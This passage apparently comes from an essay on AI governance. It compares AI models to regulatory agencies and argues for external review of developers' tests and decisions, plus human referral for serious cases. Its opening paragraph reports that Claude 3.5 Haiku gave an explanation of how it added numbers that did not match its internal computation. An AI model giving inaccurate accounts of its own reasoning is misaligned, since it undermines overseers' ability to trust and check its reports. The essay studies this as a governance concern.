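Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings as well. When they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table for approximate sums. When asked how it had reached the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying. Barez and colleagues use this example to show that models' explanations are unreliable, but it also shows that researchers can detect a false one. Checking a model's explanation of a judgement about what is good for humanity would be much harder.

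### Which version of the comparison survives

An agency's safeguards depend on courts, legislators and members of the public who can make it respond, whereas most of the equivalent safeguards for AI models last only as long as the developer chooses to keep them. The analogy therefore does not extend to making a model a new kind of agency, with a general purpose, a duty to give reasons and some right to deference.

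A more modest version treats the developer as the agency and the model as its staff. The developer could let the model handle ordinary requests under published criteria, much as the FCC let its Broadcast Bureau handle routine renewals. It could refer specified kinds of cases to people accountable for the result. A regulator or court would then review the developer's tests, its reasons for adopting an interpretation, its list of changed verdicts and a sample of decisions, so it would not have to rely on the model's account of itself.

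Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards is a reasonable safeguard when someone can reverse a bad one or compensate the person it harmed. It is no use if the model has already helped someone attack a hospital's computers. Caputo's advice to keep people closely involved is sound for decisions that serious, but those people need enough time and knowledge to disagree with the model, and the authority to stop it.
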